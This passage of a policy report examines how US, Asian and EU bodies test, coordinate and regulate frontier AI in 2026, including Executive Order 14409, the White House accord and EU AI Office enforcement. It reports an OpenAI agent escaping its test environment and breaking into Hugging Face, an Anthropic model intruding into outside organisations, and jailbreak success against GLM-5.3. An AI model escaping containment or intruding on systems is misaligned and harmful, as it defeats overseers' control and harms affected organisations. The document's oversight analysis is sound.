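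Publishing evaluations of Chinese models also suits the Trump administration's aims. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the centre to evaluate these models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". The reports can steer American buyers towards American companies, but they are also valuable for safety. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, so a government assessment is a useful second source.

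The table shows that the Associated Press was too broad in reporting in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre has also issued guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and the draft on measuring uplift. Khanna made a narrower complaint in August, citing press reports that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The headline findings on GLM-5.2 are consistent with that, since they cover general ability, cyber and biological safeguards, and resistance to hijacking, but not censorship. If the centre did drop the subject, it abandoned work that the president's own plan had asked for.

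The order may have affected reports about American models most, but the size of that effect can't be measured from the public record because the centre was publishing little about them before June. More than 40 evaluations could have produced many informative reports, but the companies' agreements might have kept most of them private even without the order.

Security is a reasonable ground for holding some results back. A report that describes a way round an American model's safeguards could help criminals until the developer fixes the flaw. But this is a reason to delay or shorten the report. A summary published after the fix would show the public that testing had found something, without giving attackers much to use. The case for secrecy is stronger when a model has a dangerous ability that no safeguard reliably contains, because attackers could learn what to try from even a general description.

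### Answering to the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarized on 12 October a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The names of the three remain secret. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to manage the centre jointly.

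If the Commerce official was right, the arrangement dates from around April, the month Burns left. Cairncross would then already have been helping to run the centre when he reportedly told it to stop publishing. Budd addressed his letter to the same two officials and only copied Lutnick, which suggests that by June people in Congress thought those two were in charge.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

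According to both reports, authority was moving from the Commerce Department to the White House. This general claim is fairly credible because the reports relied on different kinds of sources, and the officials behind the October report had no apparent wish to embarrass the administration. The reports leave the form of the change unclear. Assigning three senior officials to new managers would be a formal transfer, while an informal request to staff would leave the official reporting line unchanged. An informal arrangement is also harder for Congress to examine, since no one would have to record who approved or changed a finding.

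A White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. This is a sensible reason for the move, and the Mythos episode supports it. The centre's findings are of little use if the people deciding whether to block a model don't hear them in time, and those people can more easily consult an official who works nearby than one in another department.

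Some people also think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, according to ABC News. Prominence is more likely, because a president can ask for a larger budget but Congress decides whether to provide it. The centre's annual allocation was still $10 million in November.

Critics fear that the new arrangement makes it easy for officials to alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope with such institutions was to rely on nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts. Nobody has produced an example of an altered finding. The closest example of muting is the publication pause, which may have had a security purpose.

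The fear is still reasonable. In September Trump asked the leading AI companies to do "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not said how it will check that they comply. The centre is the obvious body for this. If its senior staff work for the White House, they would be looking for failures in a policy that the president has publicly promoted. Japan's nuclear regulator was in a similar position when it reported to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The centre has no enforcement powers for its superiors to hold back, so it has less to lose in that respect. But its influence depends almost entirely on whether people believe its findings, and doubts about its independence would directly weaken that influence.

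### The House bill

A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, Roll Call reports. The House science committee unanimously approved the bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on 25 June. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress would have to provide the money separately, so even that amount would not be certain.

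Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Another withdrawn amendment would have lifted the bill's limit on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want the question to delay the bill. House rules also kept the bill from exceeding a spending ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

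The bill would make the centre much harder to abolish, because a president could not close it just by withdrawing an order and a commerce secretary could not drop a duty that Congress had written into law. This security might also help the centre recruit, since good researchers have little reason to join an office that could disappear after an election.

The bill would do less to address the events of 2026. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the centre could do something similar to its present work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Developers could still refuse to share a model or ignore a finding. A statute protects a body's existence more than its independence, unless Congress writes that independence into it. Press accounts of the bill mention no fixed term for the director and no right to publish without permission. Without those protections,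 a president could still dismiss a director after four days, and an official could still hold back a report.

The bill calls for a study of whether the centre needs more powers and whether it should leave NIST, either to join another part of the Commerce Department or to become a separate agency within it. Some members have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War departments, because the Commerce Department exists mainly to promote economic growth. Moving it out of Commerce would remove one source of pressure to promote the industry, but it would not have stopped the White House from stepping in.

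A broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million and have the centre license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to use these auditors but could ignore their recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats opposed how broadly it did so, which all but ended its chances in this Congress.

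Obernolte's narrower bill had much better prospects, but after the committee vote it still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses, and a member will have to reintroduce it.

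## Offices that coordinate several agencies

The American testing centre reportedly had little influence when the government forced Mythos and Fable off the market in June 2026, although the centre seems to have tested the model days earlier. Coordinating offices exist to fix this sort of problem by passing what one agency knows to another that can act on it.

### How coordination works

A coordinating office calls together the agencies with a stake in a problem, splits the work into tasks and assigns each one to an agency, with a deadline. When two agencies want the same task, or neither wants it, the office decides which one will do it or takes the question to the president or prime minister. It then collects the results and reports them to that leader.

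These offices usually have few staff and no power to fine a company or inspect a model. Their influence depends on the leader they report to. An agency head who ignores the coordinator risks a call from the president, but only while the president cares about the subject.

President Biden's AI order of October 2023 shows that central coordination can achieve a lot but can also end quickly. White House staff tracked a long list of agency tasks, and in July 2024 they announced that agencies had completed on time every task due within 270 days. This was an administrative success, though it doesn't mean the tasks were all useful. The order also required companies to share information with the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, NOTUS reports.

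### Freeman and Rossi on shared regulatory space

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), by the American law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, sets out the best-known theory of how agencies coordinate. It starts from the fact that Congress often gives several agencies power over parts of the same problem. One of its examples is cars. The Environmental Protection Agency can limit the carbon dioxide that a car emits, and the road safety agency sets fuel economy standards. Burning less fuel is the main way to emit less carbon dioxide, so both agencies were regulating the same engineering decisions. In 2010 the two agencies issued joint standards, which saved carmakers from having to satisfy two separate sets of rules.

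Freeman and Rossi describe several tools for coordinating agencies, from informal consultation and written agreements to joint rules and management by the president. They generally prefer these tools to merging the agencies, because a merger is hard to get through Congress and often moves a dispute inside the new agency instead of ending it. They accept that coordination takes time and staff, but think it can pool expertise and make it harder for an agency to drift from its legal purpose. Freeman had worked on the car standards in the White House, so the theory draws on first-hand knowledge of a successful case.

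The theory doesn't fit AI well. Both agencies in the car example already had legal power over carmakers, and the White House only had to get them to use it consistently. Few American agencies have comparable power over AI developers. If agencies can only ask a company for its model, better coordination won't let them require the company to hand it over.

Freeman and Rossi also suggest that coordination can protect against capture, since an industry has to win over several agencies instead of one. Their argument is less convincing when a president does the coordinating, because a company then needs to persuade only the president.

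### How industry shortened the June 2026 order

The Trump administration became more interested in AI safety in spring 2026, after Claude Mythos's ability to find security flaws alarmed the intelligence agencies, according to NOTUS. Officials drafted an order asking developers to give the government 90 days of access to advanced models before releasing them. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May with technology executives present, but cancelled. He told reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*.

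Trump signed a weaker version of the order without ceremony on 2 June. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that after industry complaints of overregulation, the access period had been cut to 30 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump who had already left the White House, with securing the shorter period and keeping the arrangement voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. The account of his role in the final terms comes from one unnamed source.

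This is closer to Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture than a meeting or a friendly remark would be, because a specific policy moved towards the industry's position after the industry complained. It still doesn't meet that definition, because Trump disliked the first draft anyway and nobody has shown that testers need 90 days. But the proposed testing time fell by two-thirds in under two weeks, after discussions among a handful of people.

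### Who does what under Executive Order 14409

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) divides the assessment of frontier models mainly among the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

| Body | Usual job | Part in the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treasury | Economic and financial policy | Leads a clearinghouse for software flaws and helps design the model assessments |
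| NSA | Foreign electronic intelligence and protecting military secrets | Helps design the assessments, and its director decides where the threshold for a risky model lies |
| CISA | Defending civilian government networks | Helps design the assessments and gives agencies binding instructions on cyber defence |
| White House cyber and science advisers | Advising the president | Consulted on the assessments and the threshold |
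| NIST, home of the testing centre | Technical standards | Consulted on the assessments |

The process begins with a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. A model that scores above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Public release would normally come later still, so testers might have more than 30 days before most criminals could use the model. But the developer can refuse, and the order explicitly does not authorise any compulsory licence or advance approval.

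The testing centre had already completed dozens of evaluations, yet the NSA director does not have to consult its parent, NIST, about the threshold. There is a reasonable case for letting the NSA decide, because it knows more than anyone else in government about breaking into computers. But the order covers only cyber ability, and the new process leaves out the centre's work on biology and chemistry.

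National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued three days later, tells the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The NSA is therefore helping to judge how risky a model is while trying to obtain it quickly. An eager customer may test strictly because it doesn't want a faulty product, but it also has a reason not to annoy the supplier.

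### Turf, money and secrecy

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, lists a lead agency for every task. It lists the NSA as the lead for the benchmark and the Treasury as the lead for a framework through which companies disclose their models. The order makes the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly responsible for both. The researchers were probably making a sensible guess about who would do the work, but the agencies may also be unsure which of them should lead. According to the briefing, the order provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

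Senator Budd's June letter about the pause in the testing centre's publications shows the effect on accountability. He addressed it to two White House officials and copied five others, including three cabinet secretaries and the NSA director. He wanted the NSA and the centre to work together. A British MP with a similar complaint could have put it to one minister.

Budd also read the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The wording is ambiguous because one sentence covers the benchmark, the threshold and the sharing of results, and the next gives "such a determination" to the director. On the narrower reading, the director decides only the threshold. The difference matters because developers can't fix weaknesses they don't know about.

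Secrecy also makes the process hard to check. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns clients that the government may be able to widen or narrow its review without public notice. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a published test of hacking ability would help developers train models to pass it and might give attackers ideas. But if no model reaches a classified threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the models are safe or the threshold is too high. The Congressional Research Service adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models would become a target for hackers.

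The government's strongest action of the summer, the withdrawal of Mythos and Fable, did not use the assessment process. It came within two weeks of the signing, well before the process was due on 1 August. The withdrawal shows that the government could act quickly on a model it considered dangerous, but it is not evidence that the new arrangement works. It may also have made developers warier of volunteering their next models.

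### The accord of September 2026

The next attempt at coordination was between the government and the companies. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump signed an order on what agencies should call the technology, which gave no one new power over it.

The accord has more substance. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team, and then an independent outsider, should check that this monitoring works. A committee of the board of directors should receive all the reports and make sure that problems are fixed.

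Large companies check their accounts in roughly this way, but the law requires those audits, the outside auditor has to be registered, and a federal agency can punish a company for lying to investors. The accord has similar layers of checks but no such agency. The company chooses its auditor and the audit reports go to its own board, so a government official might never learn that a model had failed. Trump called the accord morally binding, and the signatories accepted that parts of it might eventually belong in law.

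The accord is also poorly coordinated with the government's own testing. Microsoft, which has an agreement with the testing centre, did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not among the centre's announced partners. A coordinator could have used the signing to get every company into both arrangements with little effort from the government.

### Clayton's task force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later. Its leader, Jay Clayton, had faced a Senate confirmation hearing for director of national intelligence only in July. Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices company accounts, during Trump's first term. That experience makes him a less surprising choice than the intelligence job suggests, especially since the accord is built on audits and board committees.

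ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Early reports differed on who was in charge. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) names Clayton and Ferguson as joint leaders, while The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) names all four and adds that Trump had not said what powers they would have.

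Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that the task force's purpose is to make sure that "we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and that Americans' interests come first, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). The task force is also supposed to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). It therefore has a dual mandate, and the promotion goal is easier to measure because a ranking of the best models shows within days whether America is ahead.

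The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for answering questions about the government's role. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group asked the president's council of outside science advisers to evaluate risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use science, and the control of models and accountability for them. This list is much better than the one in the June order because it covers biology and the possibility that developers lose control of a model.

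Four days after the meeting, Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that opinions of Clayton in Washington were mostly positive and that the group was focusing on how to use current law to make companies behave responsibly. Praise that early reflects Clayton's reputation rather than results. The focus on current law is more promising, because the Federal Trade Commission can already act against companies that deceive the public and has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. A developer that advertised an independent audit and never had one might face a similar case. With Ferguson in the group, Clayton could make part of a voluntary accord enforceable without a new statute.

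Clayton also has an advantage over most White House advisers on AI in holding an established office with a basis in statute. Congress created the post of director of national intelligence in 2004 because agencies had failed to share what they knew before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The director can influence the intelligence agencies' budgets and regularly testifies to Congress. Neither helps much with the Commerce Department or the Treasury, where Clayton depends on Trump's support like any other coordinator. Having an intelligence chief in charge may also make the work more secretive, although the group has promised to consult consumer and religious organizations.

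### The NSA's request to two laboratories

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*, the agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. On 5 December the companies announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the codes that protect the internet. Their joint statement contains no promise to pause. They had told the government first, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

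A request like this can influence a laboratory's research more directly than anything the Super Intelligence Force had done by then, and it came from the NSA, an intelligence agency that has existed since 1952. The NSA did not need an AI mandate, because the companies knew it employs people who understand the findings. Apart from the NSA's expertise in mathematics, the companies had reason to listen because the government is a large customer and had used export controls and a supply chain designation against Anthropic earlier in the year.

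The NSA has its own conflict of interest here, because it protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, often when both use the same mathematics. A secret weakness can therefore endanger the codes it protects while helping it break others. It publicly favoured protection that week, urging operators of the most sensitive US networks on 2 December to move quickly to newer codes. But an agency that wanted to exploit the weakness for a while would also ask the companies to keep quiet.

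The United States already has a procedure for a closely related conflict. When officials learn of an unknown software flaw, agencies including the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to debate whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw for spying. The published rules date from 2017, before AI could discover such flaws, and it is unclear whether they cover a weakness that a company has found in the mathematics itself. A request from the NSA alone leaves out the agencies that would represent banks and ordinary users.

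There is still a good argument for a quiet request. If a model can find a way to break a widely used code, a few weeks of restraint could protect a lot of people, and a formal process might leak. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepted the need for careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The main weakness of the NSA's approach is that the public doesn't know what would end the pause, or who would be held responsible for it if foreign attackers found the same flaw first.

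### South Korea, Japan and Malaysia

Several Asian governments have created more permanent offices to coordinate AI work across agencies. South Korea and Japan have gone furthest, with statutory bodies under the head of government. Malaysia has a more modest office inside a ministry.

| Office | Legal basis | Head | Promotion goal | Safety output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Super Intelligence Force | The president's decision | Director of national intelligence | Keep the American lead | A commissioned study of risks |
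| South Korea's presidential AI committee | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | The president | Become one of the world's top three AI powers | Recommendations to ministries |
| Japan's AI Strategy Headquarters | AI Promotion Act of 2025 | The prime minister | Make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI | A national plan that includes a larger safety institute |
| Malaysia's National AI Office | A government decision | Its own director, under the digital minister | Spread AI and attract investment | Work on an ethics code and a governance bill |

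A statute has made the position of South Korea's AI committee more secure. President Yoon Suk Yeol launched the first version by decree in September 2024 and lost office the following April. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, relaunched it a year after the first launch, with a new name and new members. The AI Basic Act now provides for such a committee whoever is president, but it can't ensure that the president attends the meetings or takes an interest in them. The science ministry enforces the act's safety duties and the safety institute does the testing, so the committee's contribution to safety is hard to separate from theirs.

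In Japan every cabinet minister belongs to the headquarters, so departments cannot easily claim that they were not consulted, but a minister may assume that someone else is handling a problem. Japan partly avoids this by having a minister for AI strategy. The AI Promotion Act lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but it has no penalties for companies that ignore the advice.

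Japan's system faced an early test in January 2026, when the Cabinet Office asked the social media company X to stop its chatbot, Grok, from producing sexualized images of real people. X restricted the feature at about the same time, but several other governments were also pressing it, some with the power to impose fines, so Japan's request was probably a small part of the reason. Still, the case suggests that a coordinating system can respond to a specific harm within weeks when one minister is responsible for doing so.

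Malaysia's office opened in December 2024 with about 10 million ringgit (a little over $2 million). It has a planning role and no authority over other ministries, and its minister has to negotiate with colleagues of equal rank. Its most useful contribution to safety could be the governance bill, which would give another body the legal powers the office lacks.

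## AI bodies with legal powers: the European Union, Spain and China

An AI developer that refuses to answer the European AI Office's questions risks a fine under the EU AI Act. Spain has a national agency that supervises AI under the same law, and China's Cyberspace Administration decides which chatbots the public can use. Testing institutes and coordinating offices cannot threaten companies with fines and depend on companies' goodwill or a political leader's attention.

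The power to compel matters most when a company does not want to cooperate. The companies that withheld new models from the British institute at the White House's request broke no British law. But a regulator that can punish a company also has to state its legal grounds, hear the company's defence and expect a lawsuit, so it will often be slower than a tester who can send an engineer a list of flaws.

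### The AI Office's place in the Commission

In January 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive, decided to create the AI Office. The Office belongs to Directorate-General Connect, the department in charge of digital technologies, according to TechRepublic's *What is the EU's AI Office?* That department also funds AI research and encourages European companies to use more AI.

The AI Act gives its powers over model developers to the Commission, which delegates the work to the Office. The Commission therefore decides on fines, and the Office can't impose one against the wishes of the politicians above it. But those politicians can't abolish the powers on their own, because that would take a new law passed by the European Parliament and the member states.

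The Office also has a dual mandate. The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists the Office's tasks, which include both investigating possible infringements and encouraging AI "to enhance the EU’s competitiveness and economic growth". Two of its six units, AI Safety and Regulation and Compliance, do most of the enforcement. The other four cover robotics and research, innovation policy, health, and AI for social purposes.

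In July 2026, about half of the Office's 145 staff worked in its two enforcement units, with 38 in safety and 34 in compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

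The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement in the 2027 budget. Even if the safety unit got all of them, it would have only 76 people, and the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for developers recommended 100.

The Office's budget is harder to establish. According to the personal website veda.ng, the Commission reallocated €46.5 million to set up the Office in 2024. That was a one-off sum, so it can't be compared directly with the British institute's £66 million a year.

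### From a question to a fine

The AI Act sets its strictest rules for models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A developer must notify the Commission when it expects a model to cross that threshold, but it doesn't need anyone's approval to launch the model. Under the code of practice, the developer also submits a report on the model's safety tests by the time of release, or up to 15 working days later in some cases.

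If the Office has doubts about a model, it starts with technical dialogue with the developer, which the European Commission's FAQ answer *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls a "first tool of choice". The formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information request | Demand documents and answers | It must state its legal basis and purpose |
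| Evaluation | Get access to the model and test it, with outside experts if it wants | The information is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Required measures | Tell the developer to obey the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | An order to reduce a systemic risk needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company sees the preliminary findings and can reply |
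| Appeal | Defend its decision in the EU's courts | The courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can penalise a company just for refusing an information request, without going through every step, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

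The Commission needs national authorities to physically force anyone to comply, a limit that *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) also mentions. Appeals can also be very slow. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel about €1.06 billion in a competition case in 2009 and lost the final appeal over it in 2024. But an appeal doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so an order to withdraw a dangerous model could take effect before the appeal was decided.

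### What began on 2 August 2026

All the powers in the table above took effect on 2 August 2026. Until then, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking the rules for general-purpose models, which had already applied for a year. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), from that date chatbots also had to tell users that they were dealing with AI, and enforcement began for the Act's bans on practices such as harmful manipulation.

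The duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are a large part of the Act, but they did not start that day. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that a package of amendments known as the AI omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The package also bans, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

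The omnibus also extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, and to AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including police, courts, banks and products with their own safety laws. The Office generally supervises ChatGPT, because OpenAI makes both the model and the chatbot. If a small German company builds a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model, a German authority supervises the tool and the Office supervises the model.

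### The first four months of enforcement

In its first four months with these powers, the Commission used only the first of them.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 24 August | First formal information requests to developers of general-purpose models |
| By 9 October | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that attacked other organisations |
| November | Further questions to both companies |
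| 6 December | No formal investigation, evaluation, order or fine announced |

The AI Office's August requests for information were broad, and companies whose models carry systemic risk got additional questions. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and says supervision had been "very cooperative" until then.

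The later requests concern two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), from the German news agency dpa-AFX, reported the requests on 9 October. The AI Office sent them after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). This is the clearest example so far of what legal powers add, because a voluntary testing body could only have asked the companies again.

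In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The answers might show real improvements, but the companies had reasons to improve anyway after two embarrassing incidents.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

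The Act's exemption for research is probably the biggest legal obstacle. Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers doubt that the Act covers them (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The Act gives this view some support because it requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' "development" as well as their sale and use. The companies could reply that this duty covers only risks from models already on the market, and that an unreleased model is still research. If they are right, the Office has little power over a model before its release, when its developer knows least about it.

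The Office may have been slow. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, but the Commission seems to have sent its questions on the breach about two months after its powers began. On 11 September a spokesperson said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such a threat may influence a company before any formal step, though nobody outside the companies can tell whether it did.

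The Commission also had political reasons for caution. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and said the bloc would pay "a very big price". An independent EU agency would have faced that pressure too, though perhaps less directly.

### Whether promotion has influenced a decision

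Two decisions are recorded well enough to examine. One is the drafting of the code of practice, a voluntary guide to how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts chaired the nine-month process, and more than a thousand people and organisations took part. As the code neared completion in 2025, critics said several American companies had privileged access and too much influence over the text.

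Gardhouse and colleagues repeat this complaint, but they cite an article co-written by Amin Oueslati, one of their own paper's three authors. The two publications are therefore a single accusation from people close to the process, not independent findings.

One change between the drafts and the final code did favour the companies. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory would have to assess, and the final list omits it. Developers had argued for a shorter list, but some safety researchers also wanted the code to concentrate on catastrophic risks, which remained on the list. The Act gives developers a leading role in drafting such codes, so they would have had influence wherever the AI Office was placed. Meta's refusal to sign is weak evidence that the code did more than grant companies' requests.

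The other decision is the delay to the safety duties for high-risk AI, and its promotional motive is unusually easy to document. The AI Office, which is responsible for much of the Act's enforcement, lists the omnibus containing the delay on its page under "Initiatives promoting the development and adoption of AI". The Council, which represents the member states' governments, called the omnibus a "decisive step towards a more competitive European Union".

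There was also a practical reason for the delay. The technical standards that companies were supposed to use to show compliance were late. Gardhouse and colleagues, who are generally critical of the EU's arrangements, call this a key factor. Without a delay, companies would have had to obey the rules from August 2026, before the standards bodies expected to explain them in the last three months of the year.

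A separate enforcement agency probably wouldn't have prevented the delay. The Commission proposed the delay as part of a programme to simplify EU law in many fields, and in 2025 it had also postponed rules on companies' environmental and social reporting, which belong to a different department. An independent agency could have objected publicly, which an office inside the Commission can't easily do, but the delay had wide support in Parliament. Members approved the AI omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

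The delay also left the Office's strongest powers, those over general-purpose models, unchanged. While the omnibus was still a proposal, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that it would not directly affect them. If the department had wanted to spare the largest developers, those powers would have been the obvious ones to weaken first. The case for separation therefore rests more on what might happen in an investigation than on either of these decisions.

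### What "Regulating AI Agents" says about capacity

Gardhouse and colleagues studied how well the Act and its institutions can handle AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little human supervision. They found that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but that the authorities may struggle to see what the agents are doing.

Several companies usually share responsibility for one agent. One trains the model, another builds the agent, a third supplies a tool such as a payment service, and a fourth deploys the agent. The AI Office supervises the model developer, a national authority may supervise the agent builder, and the toolmaker often has no direct duties under the Act. If the agent does harm, a company must report a serious incident only if it can establish a causal link to its own system or model, which can be difficult when each company has only part of the record.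 Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body should pool the information that authorities already collect.

The information also comes at the wrong time, because most of the Act's reporting happens before a product goes on sale, while an agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions it gets later. The Commission's recent questions support this criticism. In November, four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been.

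Critics also complain that companies decide for themselves which rules apply to them. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40%. That study dates from March 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted the Act, so the experts were working from a draft. The final text has more exceptions, which may have made classification harder.

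Their most concrete evidence is about pay.

| Employer | Base pay for technical roles |
| --- | --- |
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies in Europe | $241,000 to $422,000 |

The gap in take-home pay is smaller than the table suggests, because EU staff pay an EU tax in place of national income tax and many get allowances for living abroad. Still, the Office can't pay nearly as much as the British institute, its more relevant competitor. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* also attributes the Office's hiring problems to slow recruitment and pressure to hire from a balanced mix of member states. Neither has much to do with whether a body promotes AI, but an agency outside the Commission might have been able to write its own hiring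 rules.

METR has about 30 staff and works almost entirely on the risks of agents. The AI Office's safety unit is only slightly larger and also has to cover biological weapons, manipulation and the other risks in the code. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the comparison alarming. The comparison is a little unfair, because METR invents new tests while a regulator can hire outsiders to run existing ones. In 2025 the Commission sought bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. But the Office still needs enough expertise to tell when a contractor or a developer is wrong.

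It is also unclear where the Office would get the computing power for large evaluations, so the EU may find it hard to use its legal right to test models. The British institute has testers and priority access to national supercomputers, but no such legal right.

### Spain's single-purpose agency

Spain created an AI supervisor before the EU had adopted the AI Act. In August 2023, the government approved the statute of the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), which began work in A Coruña in 2024. Many other member states gave the same duties to existing authorities, such as telecoms regulators.

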